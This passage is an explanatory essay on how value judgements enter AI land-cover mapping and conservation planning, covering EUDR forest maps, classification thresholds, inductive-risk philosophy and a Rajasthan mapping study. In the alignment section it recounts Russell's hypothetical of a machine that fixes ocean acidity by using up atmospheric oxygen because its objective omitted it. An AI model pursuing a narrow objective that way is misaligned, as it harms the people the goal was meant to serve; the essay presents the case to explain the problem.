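# Value judgements in AI objectives that seem to involve no people: land-cover maps, habitat classes and conservation priorities

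## How an AI objective can seem to involve no people

Governments, companies and conservation groups use AI systems to map forest from satellite images, sort land into habitat types and choose which places to protect first. They state the goals of these systems in terms of trees, species and hectares and seldom mention people, but the results still affect people. For example, a farmer may have grown coffee under shade trees for decades. The plot looks like woodland from above, so a satellite map classes it as "forest". A European importer who checks the map may think that forest was recently cleared to grow the coffee, and refuse to buy it.

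The European Union's Regulation on Deforestation-free products (EUDR) closes the EU market to coffee, cocoa, rubber and four other commodities from land deforested after 31 December 2020. As of December 2025, it was due to apply to most companies from 30 December 2026. To check a shipment, an importer or a government agency compares the plot's coordinates with a map of past forest cover. If the map marks the plot as forest, coffee grown there appears to come from cleared land. Melvin Lippe, who studies land systems at the Thünen Institute of Forestry in Hamburg, and his colleagues examined 600 coffee plots in Mexico, each of one to five hectares. Many were decades old, so nobody could have cleared them since 2020. Yet three-quarters of the 600 appeared to break the rule when checked against the maps, according to initial results that Lippe gave in Mongabay's *Researchers find concerning gaps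 in global maps used for EUDR compliance* (2025). Lippe attributes this to agroforestry, in which crops such as coffee, cocoa or rubber grow among or under trees.

Lippe fears that large companies will stop dealing with smallholders to avoid the risk of a wrong match. Louis Reymondin, a data scientist at the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, an agricultural research institute, makes a similar prediction in *Faulty Maps May Hurt Farmers*, a trade-press report in Fresh Cup. Neither man has counted farmers who lost a sale. The report adds that the EU's forest map covers more than half the coffee-growing area of Mexico and three other countries.

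### What a mapping system is trained to do

An objective is what a system's makers build or train it to achieve, stated as a score to raise or a loss to lower. For most land maps, the objective is agreement with labels that people have already supplied. In this method, called supervised classification, the map-makers first decide on a class scheme, the fixed list of categories to which the map must assign every place. NASA's *Land Cover Classification* gives the examples of a flood map, which may need only two categories, wet land and dry land, and a standard global map, which may have seventeen.

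People then label a sample of sites, either by visiting them or by studying detailed images. For each site the satellite supplies measurements of reflected light in several bands of the spectrum, some of them invisible to the eye. Chlorophyll absorbs red light and the cells of a leaf reflect near-infrared, so a simple index of greenness divides the difference between the two by their sum:

(near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

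Dense foliage scores close to 1 and bare ground close to 0. Wild trees and shade trees over coffee can both score high. A trained model uses more complex combinations of bands, and often the texture and surroundings of a place, but it works from the same kind of evidence.

*Human-Machine Collaboration for Fast Land Cover Mapping* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that takes in four-band aerial photographs of the United States, with pixels one metre across, and uses four classes: water, forest, field and impervious surface, such as roads. For every pixel, the model produces four probabilities that add up to 1, and the finished map can show the most likely class. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the probabilities fit the labelled samples. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label a person chose. If p is 0.9,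 the loss is about 0.1; if p is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training program lowers the average loss over all the samples.

The map's makers test it against labels they did not use in training. The accuracy score is the share of labelled places where the map and the label agree. Robinson and colleagues collected new labels for this test because the existing reference map was only 90 to 95% accurate. They also warn that models of this kind are biased towards the places their training data came from. A network trained on data from the Chesapeake Bay region, in the north-eastern United States, did poorly in the Midwest.

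A four-class scheme has no class for agroforestry, so the person labelling the coffee plot in the sample has to choose between "forest" and "field", and may well choose "forest". The model learns to do the same. When the testers come to a shaded plot, the map matches the reference label, "forest", and the accuracy score goes up. The model has met its objective of matching the labels, though none of them describes what the farmer does. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for judging an AI system by the real-world consequences of deploying it, and against judging it by the accuracy of its predictions. By that standard, one would have to know what buyers, officials and banks do with the word "forest" before calling the map a good one.

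### Land cover, land use and habitat

The word "forest" can describe what stands on the ground or what people do there. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) defines land cover as "the observed (bio)physical cover on the earth's surface", and land use as the activities and inputs by which people produce, change or maintain that cover. Satellites record land cover, which is a poor guide to land use, but governments mostly want to know about use. Camara and DeSimone point out in *Land Cover and Crop Classification Schemas for Agricultural Statistics* that a field of wheat and a field of wild grass may look nearly identical to a sensor, and that the same stretch of grass could be a pasture, a park or an airfield.

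The coffee plot's cover is trees and its use is farming. The EU regulation's definition of forest combines cover and use, requiring a certain tree cover but excluding land in agricultural use. A map of tree cover is therefore correct to label the plot "forest", but the same label is wrong under the regulation. Someone has to choose a definition of forest before a map's errors can be identified. False forest is land that the map shows as forest but that does not meet the chosen definition, and missed forest is land that meets the definition but that the map does not show as forest.

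Better data settles some of these ambiguities. Fallow land, which a farmer is resting, and abandoned land, which nobody intends to farm again, both look like bare soil in a single image, and a family that means to plant next year has a stake in which label the map uses. Camara and DeSimone recommend following each pixel through the seasons, because a sequence of images can often separate land uses that look alike on a single day. The same approach helps to tell pasture from natural grassland and, with enough labelled examples, might even identify coffee grown under trees. But it cannot settle whether coffee under trees should count as forest. Camara and DeSimone describe agroforestry as both "Forest" and "Agriculture", so anyone applying a scheme of mutually exclusive classes has to make an arbitrary choice.

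"Arbitrary" is perhaps too weak a word for this choice, since people can have reasons to make it either way. Someone who cares about carbon or shade for birds has a reason to group the plot with forest, while someone who cares about the farmer's right to sell has a reason to keep it separate. The choice is a value judgement because facts alone do not settle it; it depends on what people think matters, and to whom. Philosophers of science debate how far such judgements reach into technical work.

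A habitat class describes a place by the community of plants and animals that lives there, together with the soil, water and climate that suit them. A field's land cover might be grass, its land use hay-making and its habitat class flower-rich hay meadow. The field next door, with the same cover and use, may belong to another habitat class because its owner has spread fertiliser for thirty years and a few vigorous grasses have crowded out the flowers. An ecologist on foot can see the difference in minutes, but it can be faint in satellite images, so habitat maps rely heavily on field surveys and on the surveyors' sense of what a typical meadow looks like. The flowers also depend on people continuing to mow, so a class that sounds purely natural can depend on a farming practice.

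### From a map to a decision about land

Maps like these are often fed into conservation prioritisation programs, which calculate which places to protect or restore first when money or area is limited. Such a program takes a region divided into parcels, a list of the species or habitats in each parcel, a target for each species or habitat, and a cost for each parcel. It returns either a set of parcels or a ranking of all of them from most to least urgent. In one common version, the objective is to meet every target at the lowest total cost. In another, the budget is fixed and the objective is to get the greatest benefit from it.

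In a simple example, a program chooses among three parcels of land. Parcel A has a rare orchid and a rare frog and costs 5 units. Parcel B has only the orchid and costs 2. Parcel C has only the frog and costs 2. If the target is to protect each species in at least one place at the lowest cost, the program picks B and C, for a total of 4, over A at 5. With thousands of parcels and hundreds of species, nobody could find the best combination by eye, so planners use a computer.

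Unlike a map, the output is close to an instruction. The people who own, graze, farm or gather on the chosen parcels may have to stop, yet the calculation includes them only if someone has quantified their loss. The program also treats whatever the mapping system produced as fact. If the forest map has labelled a coffee plot as forest, the program counts the plot as forest worth protecting.

### Alignment, and the question of whose wishes count

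Research on AI alignment tries to make AI systems do what people want, which raises the question of which people. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a principal hands a task to an agent who may not carry it out as the principal would wish. The AI system is the agent, and the principals can include the developer, the client and the people the system affects, whether or not they commissioned it. A system can therefore perform almost perfectly, and quite openly, and still be misaligned because it serves some principals at the expense of others. LaCroix concludes that we should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Alignment researchers do not always reach these questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined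 the field's most-cited papers and found that few defined human values, while many used language models as stand-ins for people.

LaCroix's question has an uncomfortable answer for the forest map. The map may suit the agency that ordered it and the importer who wants a quick check, but the only human judgements that shaped it came from those who wrote the class scheme and those who labelled the samples. Chatbots raise a similar worry. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the system learns a reward from people's judgements of its outputs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that this aligns a model with the preferences of whichever group did the judging. It is easier to suppose that there is nobody to consult about a forest map, because the map does not talk to people as a chatbot does.

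Alignment researchers have a well-known example of an environmental goal that goes wrong for people. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines asking a powerful machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, which results from rising carbon dioxide. The machine develops a catalyst that drives a very fast reaction between sea and air. The oceans recover their proper pH, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and humanity slowly suffocates. This happens because the objective left out oxygen. When an objective omits something people care about, the best solution by that objective will often push the missing thing to an extreme, since using it up doesn't lower the score. Repairing the objective one omission at a time is also hard. In a podcast for the World Economic Forum, Russell adds oxygen to the list of things to spare, but the reaction then poisons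 the fish, and adding the fish still leaves out the seaweed.

Forest maps and lists of protected land can fail in this way too. A prioritisation program that ignores grazing will select grazing land as if nobody used it. The coffee plot differs from Russell's ocean example because the goal itself contains a contested judgement about what counts as "forest". Chemists share a definition of acidity, and nobody in the ocean example disputes what restoring it would mean, so the harm comes entirely from what the objective leaves out. Even if the forest map's objective included a clause about sparing farmers, the system would still need to know which land is forest, and someone would still have to decide whether the coffee plot counts.

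Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and so ask before doing anything drastic. That would help in the ocean example, where almost everyone would give the same answer about the oxygen. A mapping system that asked whether shaded coffee is forest would get one answer from a grower and quite possibly another from a forest ministry. Russell acknowledges the general difficulty in *If We Succeed*, where his open research problems include how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person.

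### Where the judgements enter

Value judgements enter at four points between the satellite image and the protected area. First, map-makers agree on what to call forest, pasture or wasteland, and every later step depends on these classes. Next, they decide which errors to avoid. A map tuned to catch every patch of forest will include some farms, while one tuned to leave out farms will miss some forest, and the two errors usually harm different people.

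People score habitats when they want to know how good a habitat is as well as what kind it is. A condition score measures damage against a reference state, which is the condition that the scorers take as natural or healthy. For example, a heath that centuries of grazing have kept open may score well if the reference is open heath, but it looks damaged by grazing if the reference is the woodland that would grow there without the animals.

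The last items are the weights and costs in the optimiser, the part of a prioritisation program that searches for the best set of parcels. Suppose herders graze parcel C in the toy case without owning it, so its price of 2 leaves out what they would lose. If the planners count that loss as another 2 units, C costs 4, B and C together cost 6, and the program selects A. The herders keep their pasture, and the burden moves to whoever has been using parcel A.

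## Why a technical choice can contain a value judgement

Putting a figure on a herder's lost pasture is openly a judgement about people, whereas deciding whether a pixel is forest looks more like a technical question with a right answer that better data will reveal. Many scientists and philosophers have held that such work should be free of moral and political values, an aim known as the value-free ideal. Under this ideal, moral and political values should not influence what scientists conclude from the evidence, but society may still choose which questions to fund, forbid cruel experiments and decide what to do with the results. The ideal also permits epistemic values, such as accuracy and simplicity, which serve the search for truth.

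### How much evidence is enough

The classic argument against the ideal takes up only six pages. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside some weaker arguments, for instance that scientists choose their problems according to what they value, or that they are human and bring their prejudices to work. A defender of the ideal can accept both points. Choosing a problem comes before the research, and prejudice is a failing that good scientists try to correct. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist, doing nothing but science, has to make value judgements. The argument runs:

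1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner argued that we want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We ask for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

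Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. On a land-cover map, the claim might be that a plot is forest, and the map can be wrong by labelling other land as forest or by missing forest that is there.

### From the cost of an error to a threshold

The map makes it possible to put Rudner's fourth step into numbers. Suppose a model gives a plot the probability p of being forest. Let c_F be the cost of false forest and c_M the cost of missed forest, and let a correct label cost nothing. The label "forest" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_F. The label "not forest" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_M. "Forest" is the better label, or at least no worse, when

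(1 − p) × c_F ≤ p × c_M

Adding p × c_F to both sides gives c_F ≤ p × (c_F + c_M), and therefore

p ≥ c_F / (c_F + c_M)

Suppose a model gives a plot a 0.6 probability of being forest. If missing real forest is judged four times as bad as mapping other land as forest, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the plot is mapped as forest. If mapping other land as forest is judged four times as bad as missing real forest, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the plot is not mapped as forest, even though the satellite image, model and probability are the same.

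An example with 100 such plots shows why the rule works. If the probabilities are accurate, about 60 are forest and 40 are not. Labelling them all "forest" produces 40 false-forest errors, and labelling them all "not forest" produces 60 missed-forest errors. If each missed forest carries a penalty of 4 and each false forest a penalty of 1, the total penalty is 40 for "forest" and 240 for "not forest". If the penalties are reversed, the totals are 160 for "forest" and 60 for "not forest".

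The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to put an exact value on a lost hectare or a lost sale. The same rule applies to other decisions based on uncertain predictions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives it for deciding whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual order of allocation. Setting the weight of one error at 1 and varying the other from 0.1 to 9 moves the threshold from about 0.91 to 0.1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that acting on a 5% risk means accepting up to 19 false alarms for each real case, and recommends setting the threshold on medical rather than statistical grounds. Similarly, a forest threshold of 0.2 means accepting up to four plots wrongly mapped as forest for each one mapped correctly.

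Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* that many people who use predictions never work out a threshold, and often apply a conventional one, such as one half, to every case. A two-class map that shows the more likely class uses a threshold of 0.5 everywhere. By the formula, this is right only if mapping forest where there is none is as bad as missing forest that is there. In medicine the right threshold can be very far from one half. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline that suggests considering preventive drugs for breast cancer when the predicted five-year risk is above 1.66%. They also warn that the best threshold can differ from case to case, and that a threshold ideal for a correct model may do badly with a faulty one.

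Even a default setting that nobody thought about can contain a value judgement. Magnus (2022), in *The scope of inductive risk*, considers such cases, including unreflective conventions and opaque algorithms, and argues that the values need not be those of the person using the tool. They may belong to an institution or to people who set the convention long ago.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

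The map-maker could try to avoid the value judgement by publishing only the probability, 0.6. Jeffrey (1956) made this reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, arguing that if accepting hypotheses forces scientists to make value judgements, then accepting hypotheses is not their job. In his view, they should assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

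Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence that it is safe might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not for inoculating children, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active virus" doesn't specify who will receive it. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis therefore can't serve both the doctor and the vet. Using the strictest standard for everyone would still be wrong for the vet. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the hypothesis is true, each can make a sensible decision.

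Map-makers do well to publish probabilities and let users choose the threshold. A ranger looking for illegal clearing can apply a threshold of 0.2 to a probability map, and an importer who is afraid of wrongly rejecting farmers can apply 0.8 to the same map. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests language models on this idea. In some of its questions, a model must choose whether to act on a prediction without being told the cost of one kind of error. For example, one question gives the cost of failing to help a student who may drop out, but not the cost of helping needlessly. The correct answer is to report a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision.

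Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that it is no more the scientist's job to accept this hypothesis than any other. He admitted that the objection was weighty and might even be fatal to the probabilistic view, but insisted that it could not save Rudner's view. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's version of the argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly on the grounds that they have to communicate their results in some particular form.

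Before a model can estimate the probability that a plot is forest, someone has to decide what counts as forest. Suppose labellers visit a hundred plots that look alike from above, and find that 60 are wild woodland and 40 are coffee grown under shade trees. If they label the coffee "not forest", a model trained with the usual −ln p loss minimises its loss by giving every such plot a probability of 0.6, the share labelled "forest". If they label the coffee "forest", the model minimises its loss by giving every plot a probability close to 1. An importer who classes plots as forest only above a threshold of 0.8 would pass the coffee plots in the first case. In the second, even a threshold of 0.95 would class them as forest. A probability map lets users choose the threshold later, but the class scheme and the training labels have already settled how the coffee is treated.

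Jeffrey could reply that the map-makers should publish separate probabilities for woodland and shaded coffee, and let users group them as they like. Users would regain much of the choice where the two can be distinguished in satellite data. Even where they can't, users would learn that 40% of such plots are farms. But somebody still has to decide which distinctions are worth the expense of labelling, and users can't recover a distinction from the probabilities if nobody recorded it.

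### Judgements that go into the data

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended Rudner's argument to these earlier stages. Scientists can make errors when they choose a method, sort their observations into categories or interpret the results. If such an error would foreseeably harm people outside the laboratory, Douglas argues, the scientists have to consider that harm when making these choices. They can't leave this to the people who use the results, because users seldom learn that there was a choice.

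Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours, and regulators relied heavily on the results. Experts later reread the slides twice, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry. Each of the three readings gave a different number of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify what they saw, so they decided each slide by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

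A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and the public may then be exposed to more dioxin than it should be. Counting every borderline growth as cancer protects the public better but may burden industry with needless rules. Douglas supports precautions such as hiding from the pathologists which dose each rat received, but they could not fully work here. The higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so an expert could recognise the high-dose slides, which contained most of the borderline growths. A bigger experiment would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

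People who label satellite images face much the same problem as the pathologists. They will see half-wooded plots, blurred pictures and trees that might be an orchard, and they will need some way to settle doubtful cases. If they habitually label these as forest, the model will learn to do the same, as it did with the shaded coffee.

Douglas allows values an indirect role in science, helping to decide how much evidence a conclusion needs, but not a direct role, in which they would count as reasons for the conclusion in themselves. A forest ministry that wants to report more forest can't treat that wish as evidence that a plot is forest, but it may require less evidence for the label if it decides that missing forest is the worse error. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) applies the same distinction to claims about machine-learning systems: social values may raise the amount of evidence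 a claim needs, but they may not contradict the evidence. Treating the wish as evidence and lowering the threshold both add forest to the map, so an outsider may be unable to tell which the ministry has done. It would help if the ministry announced its threshold in advance.

Douglas herself limits the argument. She says scientists need not consult moral values where there is almost no chance of error, or where an error would have no effect outside the research, as perhaps in work on beams of atoms. Much of a forest map can be labelled with almost no chance of error, so nobody has to weigh harms to label the middle of the Amazon or the middle of a lake.

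### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Inductive risk comes from uncertainty, so perfect evidence would remove it. Another argument against the value-free ideal would still apply, because it concerns the words scientists use to state their findings. Calling land "degraded" or an ecosystem "healthy" both describes its condition and judges it as bad or good. Following Bernard Williams, philosophers call such concepts "thick" and contrast them with "thin" ones such as "good" and "right", which evaluate but describe little.

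Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. Most of her examples concern human well-being, such as the finding that people with long commutes have lower well-being, but she notes that the environmental sciences make mixed claims too. "Grazing degrades heathland" would be one. An ecologist could count every plant before and after the sheep arrived, but would still have to decide which changes count as damage before saying whether the heath was degraded.

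The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could avoid making a value judgement by measuring how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. The finding then becomes a conditional: if "degraded" means having fewer than ten native plant species, grazing degrades this heath. Other people can argue about whether that is a good definition.

Alexandrova replies that scientists still make a value judgement, because there are too many possible definitions to study them all and they must judge which ones deserve attention. They can't adopt the public's definition, because members of the public disagree. Similar choices come up throughout the work, so a philosopher or an official could not make them all at the start. She adds that researchers also learn about value from facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to see secure attachment as central to a child's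 well-being partly because they knew what growing up in institutions did to orphans.

For maps, Nagel's proposal is more useful than this reply suggests. If the definition comes with the map, a grower can point out that a plot is "forest" by the map's definition but not by the law's. The grower loses this protection when someone copies the map into another system without the definition.

Alexandrova wants to keep mixed claims in science but sees two dangers. Scientists may impose a standard that the people concerned have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they have chosen a standard at all. She proposes that scientists state the value judgements in their measures and check whether the finding holds under rival definitions. If it does not, they should consult both the people concerned and the experts. The check matters because findings sometimes change with the definition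 of well-being. In a 2010 study she cites, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

The coffee plot fails the same check because whether it counts as forest depends on the definition. Under Alexandrova's third rule, the map-makers should then consult the growers, among others. Her example is the UK statistics office, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what its measure of national well-being should include. She concedes that such consultations are expensive and may not achieve much.

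### What philosophers have made of machine learning

Rudner's argument applies well to machine learning, because error rates and thresholds there are explicit. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, describes building a two-class model as an attempt to minimise the inductive risk in its intended uses. Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, goes further and argues that no learning algorithm could be free of values, even with perfect engineers and data untouched by social prejudice. Many different rules will fit the same training data, so engineers need further assumptions to choose among them. Johnson argues that even epistemic values such as simplicity can bring social values into that choice. Her example is a sleeping drug whose trials ignored the differences between men's and women's metabolisms. Treating the male body as the standard was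 simpler, but it led to women taking doses that were too high.

Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, finds parts of this reasoning too hasty. Machine learning textbooks give real epistemic reasons for preferring one algorithm to another, and a blanket claim that everything is value-laden obscures them. He still accepts Johnson's conclusion, because applying those reasons always requires other judgements.

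He attributes the value judgements to the engineers who design an algorithm, not to the algorithm itself. The interesting claim is that values are among the reasons for a choice. It would be trivial to say only that values led someone to start a project, or that the project affects things people value. He also separates the reasons that move a person from the reasons that would justify the choice. A politician who owns nursing homes may vote for better care of the elderly in order to make money, though there are good public reasons for the vote. Similarly, an engineer may use the 0.5 threshold because it was the software's default, but justifying it would require saying something about the harm each error does and to whom.

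Even deciding that a model is accurate enough involves a value judgement. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict how people's lives would turn out, in which the models scored poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that lives are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to make their policies more effective, while the opposite mistake may lead governments to waste money on algorithms that fail the people they were meant to help.

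Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, finds unexamined trade-offs in environmental measures of success too. Drones that reduce pesticide use score well on chemicals per field, but few smallholders can get them, so they may speed the shift to large single-crop farms. She also lists conservation monitoring among the tasks whose objectives people dispute.

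These arguments, illustrated by cases, don't show how often engineers think about the people their errors will hurt. Rudner made the same reservation in 1953, when he said that what scientists actually have in mind is a question for psychology and sociology, which philosophers can't settle by reasoning alone.

### The case for the value-free ideal

Defenders of the ideal can accept much of this. They can argue from a point Douglas shares, that wanting something to be true is no evidence for it. They can also grant that perfect neutrality is impossible and still try to get close to it, just as a surgeon who can't make an operating theatre perfectly sterile has good reason to clean it.

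The best argument against letting map-makers set the threshold by their own values is political. Map-makers aren't elected. If they quietly set the threshold according to their own view of what forests and farmers are worth, they take a decision that belongs to the public, and the public may never find out. The philosopher Ernan McMullin held that weighing the consequences is a matter for those who apply the science. A fixed, published standard is also more practical, because people who disagree about farming and forests can then share a map. If each map-maker adjusts the standard to the harm that worries him or her most, a reader can't tell whether a new patch of green means more trees or a different standard.

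Douglas answers that scientists speak with authority, so other people act on what they say, and that scientists are as responsible as anyone else for the harm they can foresee. That is a good reason for them to think about errors, but a weaker reason for them to settle the matter alone, and the defenders seem to be right about that. Map-makers should publish probabilities and definitions where they can, and say which labels are doubtful, so that users and governments can make the judgements openly. The map would still not be value-free, because somebody had to fix a standard, and a fixed standard favours some people over others. Rudner similarly concluded that objectivity lies at least partly in being precise about which value judgements scientists make and which they might have made instead.

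### Value-laden, arbitrary and biased

A choice can contain a value judgement without being arbitrary, although defenders of the ideal sometimes fear that admitting values means accepting any choice at all. The threshold of 0.2 follows by arithmetic from the view that missed forest is four times as bad as false forest, and people can argue about that view. Growers might show that a wrong label costs them a year's income, and ecologists might show that a cleared forest takes a century to return. A choice is arbitrary when nobody can give a reason for preferring it to the alternatives. The usual levels of statistical significance are closer to being arbitrary in this sense. A textbook that Rudner quotes says there is "nothing sacred" about them and that they became standard without any strict theoretical justification.

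A value judgement does not have to make a map biased, if bias means a tendency to be wrong in one direction. Suppose a model gives a hundred plots a probability of 0.6 each of being forest. If only 40 of them are forest by the chosen definition, the model is biased, and anyone can check that, whatever their values. If 60 are forest, the probabilities are accurate. A ranger who then applies a threshold of 0.2 will get a map that shows all hundred plots as forest, which may be suitable for choosing where to send patrols. A government statistician who used the same map to add up the country's forest would overcount by two-thirds on those plots.

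## Who chooses the classes on a land-cover map

Somebody has to decide what forest is before a map-maker can set a threshold for how sure to be when labelling a plot "forest". In *Fixed categories in a portable landscape*, the geographer Paul Robbins (2001) describes carrying a satellite image door to door in a small town in Rajasthan, in north-west India. Foresters traced a line of hills and saw trees coming back. Farmers pointed to bare soil at the edges of villages where forest had disappeared. A worker at a herders' organisation saw trees replacing grassland.

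They may have disagreed only because they were looking at different parts of the image. Robbins ran an experiment to find out how much of the disagreement came from the categories themselves.

### One satellite image, two maps

The experiment took place around the Kumbhalgarh Wildlife Sanctuary, where wooded hills rise from a dry plain of farms and scrub. Villagers depend on their crops, fallow land and the forest, and they negotiate with foresters over which parts of it to close to grazing. Both sides welcomed satellite data. The foresters were sure it would show that the forest was stable or growing, and local people believed it would show the loss of resources they needed.

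Robbins chose and photographed 27 sites with a range of vegetation and uses. In late 1999 he showed the photographs to 68 local farmers and herders and to nine foresters, and asked them to name the type of land in each, using any category they liked. For each site he kept two names, the one most local people gave and the one the foresters gave.

He then used the 27 sites as labelled samples for supervised classification, and ran the software twice on the same image from January 1999, once with each group's names. The software mapped land across the whole region as forest if it resembled the sites a group had called "forest". If the foresters had given that name to three photographs of scrub and local people to three other photographs, the software would have used different samples of forest in each run. Only the names changed between runs, so any difference between the two maps came from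 them.

Local people used 19 categories and the foresters used seven. Robbins concedes that this difference may partly reflect how few foresters he interviewed. But the local categories also included more about how land changes. Villagers called a field in short fallow *jordh* and a field in long fallow where animals graze *simada*. The foresters called all resting farmland "fallow". Their "revenue waste" category included unploughed land that was fit for crops, even though villagers valued such land for grazing, fodder and wild food.

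To compare the maps, he merged both lists into four broad classes:

| Class | Area by local labels (km²) | Area by foresters' labels (km²) | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 329 | 444 | 0.34 |
| Cropland | 111 | 103 | 0.97 |
| Bare, degraded or built-up | 91 | 35 | 0.63 |
| Grazing and fallow | 132 | 101 | 0.86 |

Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

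κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label half of 100 plots as forest. If they chose the plots at random, they would agree on about 50. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Robbins used a version that gives a separate value for each class.

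The two groups agreed almost perfectly about crops but poorly about forest. The foresters' labels produced about a third more forest than the local labels, though each map showed some forest that the other did not. The two maps shared 263 km² of forest. About 65 km² was forest only by the local labels, and 181 km², or 41% of all the foresters' forest, was forest only by the foresters' labels.

On the local map, 63 of those 181 km² were bare or degraded land, 26 were grazing or fallow, 10 were crops and 82 had no class. Robbins interprets the unclassified part as land that local people preferred not to name, but some of the gaps could be statistical, because he had also set the software to leave out the pixels that fitted worst. If only land with a different local class counts as disputed, the share falls from 41% to 22%, which is still nearly 100 km².

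An ordinary accuracy test might not have revealed the dispute, because each map could score well when tested against more labels from the same group that supplied its original ones.

### The tree behind the disagreement

Both groups counted the old woods in the hills as forest. Most of the disputed land was on the plain, where *Prosopis juliflora* (mesquite), a thorny tree from the Americas, had been spreading since the mid-1980s. Mesquite survives drought, its fallen leaves stop other seeds from sprouting, and its canopy spreads sideways within a few years. From above, it looks like dense green cover.

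Herders considered it a pest because it made poor fodder and firewood and took over pasture. Pema Ram Divasi, an elder of the Raika herding community, said of one thick stand, "That is not a true forest", and listed the native trees a true forest would have.

Robbins compared the land that only foresters called forest with a map of the mesquite scrub that had appeared since 1986. The association between the two, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.404 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Mesquite therefore explains a good part of the disagreement but probably not all of it.

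Mesquite had little commercial value, but the Forest Department praised it as a source of fuel for poor people in a region short of wood. It also helped foresters' careers, because the department judged its work largely by the area under trees and the survival rate of planted trees. "You cannot be promoted if the trees do not survive," one forester told Robbins. Researchers at a state institute had tried more than 250 imported species over 25 years, and mesquite, which is very hard to kill, stood out as the best choice for dry areas. The department's measures of success did not include fodder, so losing pasture to mesquite could count as a gain.

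### Whether the map changes the land

Robbins also makes a stronger claim, that people end up altering a landscape to suit the instrument that measures it. He calls this "reverse adaptation". Satellites detect a broad green canopy easily, and a department that knows this comes to think of forest as whatever looks like canopy from above. Its staff then plant mesquite, or at least leave it alone, and the next image shows more forest.

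Some of his evidence fits this account. Foresters of every rank told him that the spread of mesquite was visible from the air and proved the department was succeeding. Between 1994 and 1997 the state's forestry budget grew by 255% while the department's land grew only 3.6%, so most of the new money went into planting, staff and technology. Mapping was a growing part of that work.

The correlation between mesquite and the foresters' forest can't show which came first. It would look the same if the tree had spread on its own and the foresters had then counted it. Promotion based on tree survival would favour mesquite even without satellites, because an inspector can count living trees on foot. Robbins also says that few of the local managers had mapping tools yet, so satellites would have influenced them mainly by reputation. A better test would compare similar districts that took up satellite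 monitoring in different years, to see whether mesquite spread faster where monitoring started earlier. Robbins had only one region and two dates, so reverse adaptation is a plausible hypothesis with modest support.

His main result is stronger, though it comes from a small study. Nine foresters are too few to represent a profession. He chose the local people to cover a range of castes and landholdings, not at random, and only nine were women. He kept only the majority's name for each site, which hid disagreements among the local people, especially between farmers and herders. He also used judgement in merging 19 categories into four, such as when he put *kharva*, scrubby land along small streams, under forest. We can therefore infer little from the figure of 0.34 about foresters and villagers elsewhere. But the experiment shows that changing only the people who name the samples can change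 the mapped area of forest by more than 100 km².

### "Wasteland" in India

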